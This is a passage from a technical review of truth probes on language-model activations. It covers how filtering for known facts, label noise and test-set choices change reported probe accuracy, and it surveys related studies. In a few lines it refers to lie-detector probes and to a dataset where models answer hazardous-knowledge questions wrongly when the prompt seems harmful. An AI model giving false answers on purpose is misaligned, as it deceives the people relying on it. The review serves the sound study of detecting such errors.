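| The 800 known statements, from a perfect filter | 1.19 | 0° |
| Correct answer to one true/false question | 1.14 | 14° |
| Correct verdicts on statement and negation | 1.17 | 0° |
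| Open recall that rejects a quarter of known statements | 1.03 | 0° |
| All 1,000 statements, model labels | 1.13 | 24° |

Open recall lets through almost no lucky guesses, but it discards so many known statements that it is barely better than no filter. Asking about both the statement and its negation works nearly as well as a perfect filter here and avoids the tilt. Model labels are the most exposed to answer bias, because all 150 guesses stay in the data and can all end up in the same class.

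### Balancing familiarity between the classes

Researchers can limit how much unknown facts tilt the probe's direction by building true and false statements from the same names. For example, a dataset might contain two statements about each of 100 cities, one with the right country and one with a wrong country. If 20 of the cities are unknown to the model, then 20 true statements and 20 false ones are unknown, and their effects on the direction cancel out.

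Each country should also appear equally often in true and false statements. If the researcher picks each wrong country at random from a list of all countries, small countries such as Tuvalu will turn up more often in false statements than in true ones, because they have few cities. Shuffling the column of correct countries instead keeps the counts equal.

Swapping names can't balance how familiar a pair of names is. "Paris" and "France" appear together in far more training text than "Paris" and "Peru", so the true statement has the more familiar pair. Marks and Tegmark measured a related quantity, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text of each statement. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish–English translations.

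For negated statements, Marks and Tegmark found correlations of −0.63 and −0.89. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but it contains the familiar pair "Paris" and "France". They therefore also trained probes on statements together with their negations, so that a feature such as close association between two names would correlate with truth in one half of the data and with falsehood in the other.

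Adding the negation of every statement also evens out the share of statements the model knows in each class. If the model knows 90% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones, negation swaps their labels, so each class in the combined dataset is 80% known and w goes back from (1.6, 0.6) to (1.6, 0). This assumes the model understands "not" well enough to know a negated statement whenever it knows the original.

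### How logistic regression differs

The difference of means gives every statement in a class the same weight, but logistic regression weights each statement's effect on w by the gap between its label (1 or 0) and the probability that the probe currently gives it. A known true statement with a score of 5 has a probability of 0.993, so its weight is only 0.007. A contrary belief with the same score but the label "false" has a weight of 0.993, nearly 150 times as large. An unknown statement with a score of 0 has a weight of 0.5.

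Logistic regression can also memorise wrong labels when each activation has more numbers than there are training statements. A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can divide 1,000 points in any way, barring unusual coincidences in their positions. Logistic regression can therefore fit the labels on all 50 contrary beliefs and all 150 unknown statements by using accidental features of their activations, such as traces of particular city names. Training accuracy then reaches 100% regardless of how many of the facts the model knows.

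Marks and Tegmark note that when such a boundary exists, logistic regression converges towards the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. A few badly placed points can determine where that boundary goes. We can estimate the effect of the unknown statements in the 4,096-number example by assuming that the random parts of different statements' activations are at right angles, which is roughly true of random vectors in so many dimensions. Trained on the 800 known statements, both methods give a direction with a cosine of about 0.66 to the clean one. With all 1,000 statements, the cosine falls to 0.60 for the difference of means and 0.48 for logistic regression run to convergence.

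Regularisation reduces this problem by penalising large weights, commonly with a term λ|w|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Memorising an odd statement requires extra weight, so the penalty discourages it. As λ grows, the scores move towards 0, the probabilities move towards 0.5, and every statement influences w about equally. With classes of equal size, w then points in the same direction as the difference of means, which in this example would recover the cosine of 0.60. Having many more statements than there are numbers in each activation also helps, because the probe can no longer fit every label.

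Neither remedy removes a familiarity tilt. In the example with known shares of 90% and 70%, the unknown statements have 1-to-3 odds of being true. A logistic regression that fitted the data well would give them a score of about −1.1, which is a 25% probability of being true. That estimate is correct for the training set but would be wrong for a test set in which half the unfamiliar statements were true.

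### What the theory of noisy labels covers

Statisticians have general results on training with wrong labels, and some of these results support leaving the unknown statements in. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that each positive label flips with a fixed probability ρ₊ and each negative label with a fixed probability ρ₋, and that the two probabilities add up to less than 1. They show how to correct the training penalty if these rates are known. If ℓ(s, y) is the ordinary penalty for score s and label y, where y is +1 or −1, the corrected version is

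ℓ′(s, y) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ)ℓ(s, y) − ρᵧℓ(s, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

In the running example, world labels and model labels differ on about 125 of the 1,000 statements, so suppose both rates are 12.5%. For a statement with a score of 2, the correction changes the penalty from 0.13 to −0.21 if the label is "true" and from 2.13 to 2.46 if it is "false". If the clean label is "true", the noisy label is "true" 87.5% of the time, and the average corrected penalty is 0.13, the same as with clean labels.

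Natarajan and colleagues also prove that logistic regression tolerates this kind of noise if it weights mistakes on the two classes appropriately. The weights are equal when the two flip rates are equal. In one experiment with artificial data, they corrupted 40% of the training labels, and their methods still classified over 88% of test points correctly.

In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) treat each noisy class as a mixture of the two clean ones. If a share α of the "true" class belongs in the "false" class, and a share β of the "false" class belongs in the "true" class, the difference between the class averages is multiplied by 1 − α − β. With both shares at 12.5%, that factor is 0.75, the same as k − m. They prove that the classifier with the lowest error on the noisy data, averaged over the two classes,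 also has the lowest on clean data, and that the one with the highest AUC on noisy data also has the highest on clean data. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, this kind of noise would not change which probe is best.

Unknown facts violate several of the assumptions behind these results. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the chance of a label being flipped depends only on the class, so a statement about Paris is as likely to be mislabelled as one about an obscure village. In truth probe data, disagreements between the labels and what the model knows are concentrated in statements about less familiar subjects.

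Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, relax this by letting the flip rates vary from one input to another. They still require the two rates to add up to less than 1 for every input, so that each label carries some information. If η is the probability that the clean label is "true" for a given input, the probability that the noisy label is "true" is

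η′ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η)

For an unknown statement, we can treat the label as a coin toss, with both flip rates at 0.5. Then η′ is 0.5 whatever η is, and the label carries no information about the model's view. For a contrary belief, both flip rates are 1 and η′ = 1 − η, so the label is the opposite of the model's view. The guarantee therefore fails on the statements that a knowledge filter is meant to remove. It also weakens as the flip rates approach 0.5. When the two rates are equal for each input, the bound on the probe's extra error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the highest flip rate in the data. If ρ is 0.45, the bound is ten times what it would be with no flips.

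The mixture model assumes that the wrong statements in each class are drawn from the opposite class, but unknown statements form a separate group with its own average activation. The shrinkage formula still gives the right answer when this group divides evenly between the classes, because the group's average cancels, but when it divides unevenly, the formula omits the familiarity component.

The results also rely on a classifier flexible enough to fit one region of the data without changing its predictions in another. A linear probe uses a single w for all statements, so fitting the unknown ones can worsen its scores on the known ones. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that, in the worst case, even uniform label noise can make a linear classifier trained with a standard convex penalty, such as the logistic penalty, little better than random guessing. Such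 cases are rare in practice, but the result means that logistic regression is not guaranteed to average the noise away.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) show in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that when labels are noisy, linear discriminant analysis typically fails to converge on the best classifier unless the two classes are equally common. The covariance-corrected mass-mean probe is a form of linear discriminant analysis, so anyone using it with unfiltered data should use equal numbers of true and false statements.

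### Relabelling invented and fictional statements

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how a truth probe changes when unfamiliar statements are moved from one class to the other. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, including false, invented and fictional ones. They then relabelled one of these other groups as true, retrained the probe and counted how many held-out true statements it classified differently. The activations stayed the same, so any change came from the labels. They call this framework P-StaT, for Perturbation Stability of Truth.

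The invented statements came from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who had built them from made-up names. The fictional ones came from well-known stories, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", so they had probably appeared in the models' training data. As a control, Dies and colleagues also relabelled random vectors with roughly the same averages and spread as real activations. They initially tested sixteen models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, using sAwMIL, a linear probe that uses activations from several tokens. The table gives the share of true statements whose classification changed.

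| Group relabelled as true | City locations | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8–9% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Relabelling the invented statements also changed the probe's direction the most. For word definitions, the new direction was often nearly perpendicular to the old one, and the retrained probe rejected almost half of the true definitions that the original had accepted.

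Distances between the groups help explain the pattern. Dies and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. For cities, true statements were 0.40 from false ones, 0.58 from invented ones and 2.28 from fictional ones. A linear probe can easily relabel a distant group because it can use a direction that separates that group from everything else and leave the rest of the boundary mostly unchanged. The invented statements lie close to both the true and the false ones, so the probe can't relabel them without moving the boundary into the real statements.

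The damage was greatest where the truth signal was weakest. For word definitions, the Wasserstein distance was only 0.14 between true and false statements, but 0.33 between true and invented ones. That ratio would correspond to a familiarity gap of about 4.6 in the two-dimensional example above, which used a gap of 3. For cities, the gap would be 2.7. These conversions are rough, because Wasserstein distances compare whole distributions and the example compares only averages.

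Some of the gap between invented and fictional statements probably arises because different numbers of them were relabelled. There were 1,752 invented city statements but only 700 fictional ones. Among the word definitions, the 3,500 invented statements outnumbered the 2,469 true ones, so most of the enlarged "true" class was invented and a large shift is unsurprising.

The choice of probe also mattered. With a difference-of-means probe, relabelling fictional statements changed 23.9% of classifications for cities and 48% for medical treatments, while relabelling invented statements changed 1.1% and 5%. A group shifts a class average in proportion to its size and its distance from the rest of the class, so the remote fictional statements had a large effect despite being fewer. Dies and colleagues regard this as a flaw of the probe and prefer sAwMIL for measuring stability. It matters to anyone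 building a mass-mean probe because a small group of unusual statements can change the probe's direction if they all fall in one class.

Dies and colleagues later extended the work to 21 models and added a second set of invented statements. They relabelled one invented set as true and left the other among the untrue statements, so unfamiliar names appeared on both sides of the boundary. With sAwMIL, relabelling the original invented set changed about 15% of classifications for word definitions, down from 40.6%, and relabelling fictional statements changed about 12%. For medical treatments, the figures were 8.6% and 5.9%. The models and some other details also changed between the two versions, but the two-dimensional calculation does predict a smaller shift when unfamiliar statements are spread across both classes.

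## How does the choice change the accuracy that is reported?

A knowledge filter can raise a probe's reported accuracy by ten points or more without changing the probe, because researchers often filter the test statements as well as the training ones. To interpret an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know which statements the researchers tested and where the labels came from.

### One probe, several scores

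Suppose a probe reads the model's view correctly 95% of the time when the model has one, and is right half the time on unknown statements. In the running example, its accuracy against world labels on all 1,000 statements is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.8375

The middle term is very small because, when the model's belief contradicts the world label, the probe matches that label only if it misreads the belief. Even a probe that read every belief correctly would score 87.5% against the world labels on these statements.

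The same probe scores 95% on the 800 known statements alone. If the researcher instead keeps every statement that the model gets right in a single true/false question, the test set contains the 800 known statements and about 75 lucky guesses. The probe scores (760 + 37.5)/875, or 91.1%, on this set. The researcher could therefore truthfully report the probe's accuracy as 84%, 91% or 95%.

The 91% figure assumes that the probe's errors on unknown statements are independent of the model's guesses. They may not be, since the model computes its guesses from activations much like the ones the probe uses. If the probe agreed with 95% of the guesses, it would score 95% on the filtered set, where every remaining guess is right. It would still score 83.75% on all 1,000 statements, because its losses on the wrong guesses would cancel its gains on the right ones.

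Reporting AUC instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the probe's scores have a mean of 1.645 for statements the model takes to be true, −1.645 for those it takes to be false and 0 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The accuracies are then the same as before, and the AUC is 0.90 on all the statements, 0.97 on the filtered set and 0.99 on the known statements.

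### Filtering the training set and filtering the test set

Suppose that training only on known statements improves the probe's reading of the model's view from 93% to 95%. Testing on new statements with the same mix of known and unknown facts would give these results:

| | Tested on all statements, world labels | Tested on known statements only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all statements, world labels | 82.3% | 93% |
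| Trained on known statements only | 83.8% | 95% |

The 82.3% accuracy measures how well the simplest method predicts the facts in a collection like this one, which depends on both the quality of the probe and how much the model knows. The 93% accuracy does not depend on how much the model knows, so it measures how well a probe trained on imperfect labels works when the model has the relevant knowledge.

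A user who trained the probe on clean data and then applied it to unscreened statements would get 83.8% accuracy. The 95% figure is a best case, and it suits researchers who, like Tyagi and Heimersheim, want to study the probe separately from the model's knowledge.

Filtering the training data raises accuracy by 1.5 points when the test includes all statements and by 2 points when it includes only known ones. The rest of the nearly 13-point gap between 82.3% and 95% comes from the easier test. To measure the effect of filtering alone, researchers should hold the test set fixed.

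A score on known statements can also be hard to apply. Most filters compare the model's answer with the world label, but a user who needs a truth probe doesn't have that label, so they can't tell which statements the 95% applies to.

### Comparing a probe with prompting

Researchers often ask whether a probe is more accurate than simply prompting the model for an answer. If they test only on statements that the model answered correctly, the probe can at best tie, because the prompt used for filtering scores 100% by construction. In the running example, the prompt leads the probe by 9 percentage points on the filtered statements (100% to 91%), but by only 3.7 points on all 1,000 statements (87.5% to 83.8%).

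Testing only on the model's errors misleads in the opposite direction. On the 125 statements that the model answers incorrectly, the prompt scores 0% and the probe scores 32%. Nearly all of the probe's correct answers are lucky guesses on unknown statements, although the gap makes it look as if the probe recovered facts that the model failed to report.

The simplest remedy is to report the accuracy of both the probe and prompting on all the statements. Another is to filter the statements with one prompt, such as asking which country Bissau is in, and compare the probe with a different one, such as a true/false question. This still favours prompting somewhat, because a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is likely to answer another correctly too. But the score on the second prompt is no longer guaranteed. Simhi and colleagues found that models get some supposedly known questions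 wrong when the prompt changes.

A third approach selects statements by the model's confidence, regardless of whether its answers are correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) takes the half of each dataset on which the model's probability of answering "yes" is furthest from 0.5, and compares the AUC of a probe with that of the model's confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes added information for every model, with median gains of 0.18 and 0.30 for the two ways of fitting them. The models answered 39% of their confident TruthfulQA items incorrectly, so the probes had many errors to detect. On Marks and Tegmark's data, logistic regression added information for all fifteen models, but the mass-mean probe did so for only eleven.

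Probes also usually have a training advantage, because a probe may learn from thousands of labelled examples while the prompt contains none. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) offsets this advantage by fine-tuning the language model GPT2-XL on true question-and-answer pairs. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, probing the original model was 1.7% more accurate than asking the fine-tuned one. Asking the fine-tuned model was 6.9% more accurate on the SciQ dataset and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK.

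The threshold for a prompted answer also affects the reported accuracy. Marks and Tegmark set theirs so that the model labelled half of the statements true, which improved accuracy by a few percentage points. This corrects for a model that favours one answer, but it relies on knowing how many of the test statements are true. A fair comparison between prompting and a probe should give the probe the same information.

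### How filtering changes the test set

The facts a model knows tend to be easy ones. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the average failure rate of five other models predicted which questions a model would fail, with an AUC of 0.86–0.93, compared with 0.58–0.72 for a probe on the model's own activations. A filter based on one model's answers therefore mostly keeps questions that other models would also find easy.

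Testing each model's probe only on facts that model knows can distort comparisons between models, because the test sets differ. Suppose there are 600 easy statements and 300 harder ones, and that each of two models has a probe that is 98% accurate on the easy facts its model knows and 85% accurate on the harder ones. The probe scores 98% on a weak model that knows only the easy facts, but 93.7% on a strong model that knows all 900, even though the two probes are equally accurate on the facts both models know. Testing both probes on only those shared facts would remove the difference.

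Filtering can also make the classes unequal in size. If a model knows 90% of 500 true statements and 70% of 500 false ones, a perfect filter keeps 450 true and 350 false. A probe that always predicts "true" would then have an accuracy of 56% instead of 50%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, would still be 50%. Cooney and colleagues use this measure for their lie detectors.

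Some filters also concentrate labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer key of a lie detection dataset built from multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The dataset's makers had looked for questions that another model answered correctly under harmless wording but incorrectly when the prompt made the question seem harmful. The checking model disagreed with the key on 13% of the samples marked as honest and 34% of those marked as lies. One plausible reason is that models change their answers more readily when the supposedly correct answer is doubtful. The checking model makes mistakes too, but some of these "lies" may be correct answers.

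### What a complete report should state

A report should give the share of statements kept by the filter and the exact test they had to pass. It should also give accuracy at each level of knowledge, as this table does for the running example:

| Group | Statements | Probe accuracy | Prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 800 | 95% | 100% |
| Contrary belief | 50 | 5% | 0% |
| Unknown | 150 | 50% | 50% |
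| All | 1,000 | 83.8% | 87.5% |

A reader can use the separate rows to estimate accuracy on a different mix of statements. If the model knew half of the facts in a specialist field, held false beliefs about 10% and had no view on 40%, the probe would score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%. In real data, the row for known statements will also contain some lucky guesses.

The report should also state how many statements in each group are true and give accuracy on true and false statements separately. For unknown statements, the spread of the probe's scores matters as well as its accuracy. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a probe should abstain on statements the model could not have learned. A probe that scores these near 0 is better than one that makes confident guesses, although both are right half the time.

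Finally, researchers should report how they chose the threshold between "true" and "false". Cooney and colleagues repeated a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The released code did not set the threshold as the study described. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

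### What the early results can tell us about knowledge

The 2023 accuracies that researchers still cite came from datasets built in different ways. Azaria and Mitchell wanted statements based on information in the models' training data, but they did not test what each model knew. For five topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by substituting a value from another row. For the sixth, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked the results.

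Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning patterns specific to that topic. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the layer of each model that worked best on average.

| Topic | Statements | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
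| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Average of the topics | 6,084 in total | 71% | 83% |

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the models were trained on more text about cities and companies than about elements and most animals. If a probe is right on 95% of the statements a model knows and half of those it doesn't, and the model has no contrary beliefs, the probe's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45k, where k is the share of statements the model knows. By this formula, OPT-6.7b would know 69% of the statements about cities and 27% of those about elements, which is believable. But it would know only 40% of the scientific facts, which include statements as basic as "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain", so missing knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

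Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets contained fewer facts that a model might not know. The datasets covered cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, common Spanish words, and comparisons between numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. One of the two researchers, a Spanish speaker, removed words with several good translations. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three fitting methods.

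Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on three uncurated datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's 1,200 company statements, 4,450 statements from CommonClaim and 31,960 from CounterFact. CommonClaim includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which they count as true although the answer depends on whether the context is cooking or botany. A low score on such data may come from bad labels rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. For comparison, they trained another logistic regression directly on each test dataset. If that probe also does badly, poor transfer from the original training data can't be the only problem.

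Several other differences could explain why the curated results look much better than the 71% and 83%. Marks and Tegmark's strongest results came from models two to ten times as large. They read the activation at the full stop and chose the layer by testing which activations affected the model's answers, whereas Azaria and Mitchell tried five fixed layers. Azaria and Mitchell's templates also produced awkward sentences such as "The llama has a diet of herbivore". The type of model mattered too, because the same kind of probe was 12 points more accurate on Llama 2-7b than on OPT-6.7b with identical statements. Llama 2-7b may have known more of the facts, or it may have represented the ones it knew more clearly.

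*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's averages to within a percentage point, then rebuilt the dataset to exclude facts the models seemed not to know. It kept a true statement only if the model ranked it among the most probable 10% of possible completions. But it also replaced the random false statements with plausible ones, because some of the originals, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", were absurd.

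On the five topics that Servedio and colleagues rebuilt, the best average accuracy for Llama 2-7b was 74% when they trained on the original data and 77% when they trained on the new data, down from 83% for the same topics in the original dataset. Removing apparently unknown facts should have raised accuracy, so the harder false statements probably outweighed that benefit. They made both changes together, so we can't measure either effect alone. They also warn that models often assign similar probabilities to sentences they have and haven't seen, which makes probability a doubtful test of knowledge.

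The rebuilt set for Llama 2-7b has 1,570 statements, down from 5,472, and 116 of them are about animals. An accuracy of 63% on those 116 statements has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

Servedio and colleagues also built a test set that shows how a filter can lower a probe's accuracy. They asked each model quiz questions ten times and kept those for which about half of the answers were correct, which removed the facts the model knows best. The probe's average accuracy on these answers was only about 59% for Llama 2-7b, even when it was trained on the same kind of data.

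### How later models score on the same datasets

Newer models do much better on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Haller and colleagues report AUCs of 0.59, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These AUCs are not directly comparable with the 2023 accuracies. An AUC of 0.96 would correspond to an accuracy of about 89% if the scores in each class followed normal curves with equal spread. Haller and colleagues also mixed the topics before dividing the data, so their probes were trained and tested on the same topics.

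Prompting has improved even more. Azaria and Mitchell's prompts, some of which included several labelled examples, got at most 56% accuracy from OPT-6.7b. With six examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as the probes. Much of the probes' advantage over prompting in 2023 may therefore have come from using a model that was bad at answering true/false questions.

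Later studies don't always use the full datasets. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) uses 186 statements about element symbols and 164 about animal classes, instead of Azaria and Mitchell's 930 and 1,008 statements on those topics. A narrower selection may be easier or harder than the original, so its scores don't show how much models have improved.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes reached nearly perfect AUCs from the early to middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B on Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset. They did just as well on negated statements and on statements about two cities. But when statements gave how many of five listed cities were in a particular country, even a probe trained on that task had an AUC of only 0.82 at a later layer. Every task used the same kind of geographical fact, so filtering only for cities whose location the model knew would not have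 prevented the drop.

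## What have experiments found when different labels were compared?

No published study appears to have trained the same probe on all the statements in a dataset and then on only those the model knows, while keeping the number of statements and the mix of topics fixed. Several studies come close, but each changed something else along with the labels. They suggest that training data built around one model's knowledge helps a probe catch that model's own errors, and that when a model is usually right, labels taken from it work almost as well as labels based on facts about the world.

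### Generic and model-specific training data

The 2024 work on ignorance and error by Simhi and colleagues comes closest to testing knowledge filters. They applied their six-answer test to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then asked the known questions again with prompts that made mistakes more likely. This separated the answers into errors from missing knowledge, errors despite knowledge, and correct answers.

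The most effective of these prompts opened with three questions answered wrongly, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. It made the models err on 11–24% of the questions they had known the answers to. For Llama on TriviaQA, this produced 14,154 correct answers, 1,675 errors despite knowledge and 7,356 errors from missing knowledge. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9–51% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors from missing knowledge.

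The models' activations also differ somewhat between the groups. A linear classifier using the activation at the end of the answer sorted the three groups with 60–70% accuracy when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% with milder prompts, compared with 33% by chance. A training set that labels every wrong answer "false" therefore mixes two partly distinct kinds of activation.

Simhi and colleagues then compared two ways of building training data. The generic dataset paired each question with its correct answer and with a plausible wrong answer that a Mistral model had been asked to write. They used the same generic dataset for all three models, regardless of what each one knew. The model-specific dataset contained only questions the model knew the answer to, with the answers it gave after the misleading prompt. They added that prompt to the generic data too. From each dataset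 they took up to 1,000 examples per class, set aside 30% for testing, and trained linear classifiers on the rest.

All the classifiers were tested on the model-specific data, and those trained on generic data did worse for all three models and both question sets. The gap is plotted layer by layer, but no average is given.

This experiment compares filtered questions with unfiltered ones, not world labels with model labels, because both datasets take their labels from the answer key. The wrong answers also differed between the datasets. The generic classifiers were trained on errors that Mistral had invented, then tested on mistakes that each model had actually made. The other classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of mistake, which would give them an advantage even if filtering had no effect.

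Simhi and colleagues point out that the generic data gave Mistral no advantage, although Mistral had written the wrong answers. But writing a wrong answer on request is different from making a mistake, so this only partly removes the concern. They also found that a mismatch can matter by itself. When they trained on errors from one misleading prompt and tested on errors from another, accuracy at layer 15 fell by about 5 percentage points on average, even though both sets contained only known questions. A cleaner test would keep Mistral's invented answers and remove the questions each model didn't know.

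In a second experiment, they tried to predict errors from the last token of the question, before the model had answered. Classifiers trained on model-specific data could do this to a useful degree, while those trained on generic data did no better than chance and sometimes worse. The generic data was at a disadvantage because it contains each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the activation at the end of the question is the same both times. The classifier therefore had to train on activations from after the answer. A classifier that works before the answer also differs from a truth probe, because it predicts whether the model is about to make a mistake and has no statement to assess.

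Simhi and colleagues report in a footnote to their 2025 HACK paper that a probe trained on data not specific to the model was worse at detecting the model's own errors. They give no figures and use the same three models and two question sets, so the result adds little independent evidence.

### Uncertainty labels and correctness labels

*Semantic Entropy Probes* makes a cleaner comparison because it changes the labels while keeping the models, questions, activations and type of probe the same. One set of labels records whether the model's answer was correct, and the other records whether its sampled answers agreed with one another.

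To measure agreement, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used another language model to group those with the same meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0, while five that mean "Naples", three that mean "Rome" and two that mean "Berlin" have an entropy of 1.03. The researchers split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, using the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict each question's group.

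Suppose we turn the 1,000 statements of the running example into questions, and the model's guesses on the 150 unknown ones vary from sample to sample. Correctness labels and entropy labels would then disagree on 125 questions. Correctness labels put the 75 lucky guesses in the same class as the known facts, whereas entropy labels put the 50 contrary beliefs in that class.

The researchers tested how well both kinds of probe predicted whether answers were correct, using four question sets. They measured performance by AUC, and a point here is 0.01 AUC. When the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, the average difference ranged from 2.0 points in favour of correctness labels to 2.8 points in favour of entropy labels across six combinations of model and answer length. On question sets that the probes had not been trained on, entropy labels gave better predictions in all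 six cases, by 7.7 to 10.5 points for short answers and by 2.2 and 6.2 points for the two models that gave longer ones.

The paper offers two explanations. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from activations than correctness, which also depends on the outside world. Entropy probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness, which supports this explanation. The second is that a correctness probe may learn patterns that hold only for its training questions, such as which subjects the model does badly on. This would apply even if every label were right. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

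Entropy labels can partly reflect question format. One question set, BioASQ, includes many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few distinct answers. A probe can do well on BioASQ just by detecting the format, and entropy labels had an especially large advantage in transfer there. However, format can't fully explain the probe's predictions. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted uncertainty fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

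Later work found that uncertainty is a poor way to detect errors when models are confidently wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used AUC to compare how well semantic entropy and a probe trained on correctness labels detect wrong answers on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
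| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The entropy in this table is computed by sampling answers, which takes more compute than running the probe. Entropy still did worse than the probe on Qwen, which gave consistent answers to many questions whether it was right or wrong. Those answers all had an entropy near 0, but the correctness probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score. Phillips and colleagues then combined the two scores in a logistic regression, which generally did better than entropy alone. Adding the correctness probe also helped when the uncertainty score came from a semantic entropy probe. The clearest exception was the hardest set of medical questions, where adding the correctness probe to sampled entropy did not reliably help the system meet a target error rate.

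Entropy labels are weakest on popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, against 0.77–0.92 for probes. The average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, so the models were nearly as consistent when wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model gave an average probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, which is close to guessing. Entropy labels are therefore a reasonable way to find facts a model doesn't know, but they can't identify its false beliefs.

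The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a method called "semantic entropy probes" but trains it on whether answers were correct, so its scores for that method are not evidence about entropy labels.

### The model's verdicts as labels

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, come closest to replacing world labels with model labels. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check each statement step by step and then state the probability that it was correct, and they used that probability as the statement's label. The probe, a small neural network, took the activation at the end of the model's response as its input.

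For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same activations with world labels. They also trained one with world labels on activations from the bare statement, as Azaria and Mitchell had done. The table gives accuracy against world labels on three collections: Azaria and Mitchell's statements, ChatGPT's responses to difficult questions (HaluEval2), and continuations of Wikipedia articles by six language models (HELM).

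| Method | Simple statements | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with reasoning | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Probe on the response, model labels | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Probe on the response, world labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Probe on the statement, world labels | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |

Using model labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on the simple statements, or about 11 of the roughly 1,260 test statements, and by 6.2 and 9.4 points on the other two collections. One would expect this if the two kinds of label mostly agree on simple facts and differ more often where the model makes more mistakes. On those two collections, the choice of labels also affected accuracy more than the choice of activations, which changed it by 3.4 and 4.2 points.

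On all three collections, a probe trained on the model's labels was more accurate than asking the model directly. This is consistent with the theory of noisy labels, since some of the model's errors can average out during training. But part of the gain may come from probes always choosing the more common class, which would explain why all three probes scored exactly 93.22% on HaluEval2's open-domain questions.

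The tests score every probe against the facts, which favours world labels and doesn't show which probe reads the model's views more faithfully. On the other hand, Srey and colleagues trained on model labels with a loss function designed to tolerate mislabelled examples, so ordinary training might have produced a larger gap. Their probe also read an activation from after the model had reached its verdict, and that activation may simply record the verdict.

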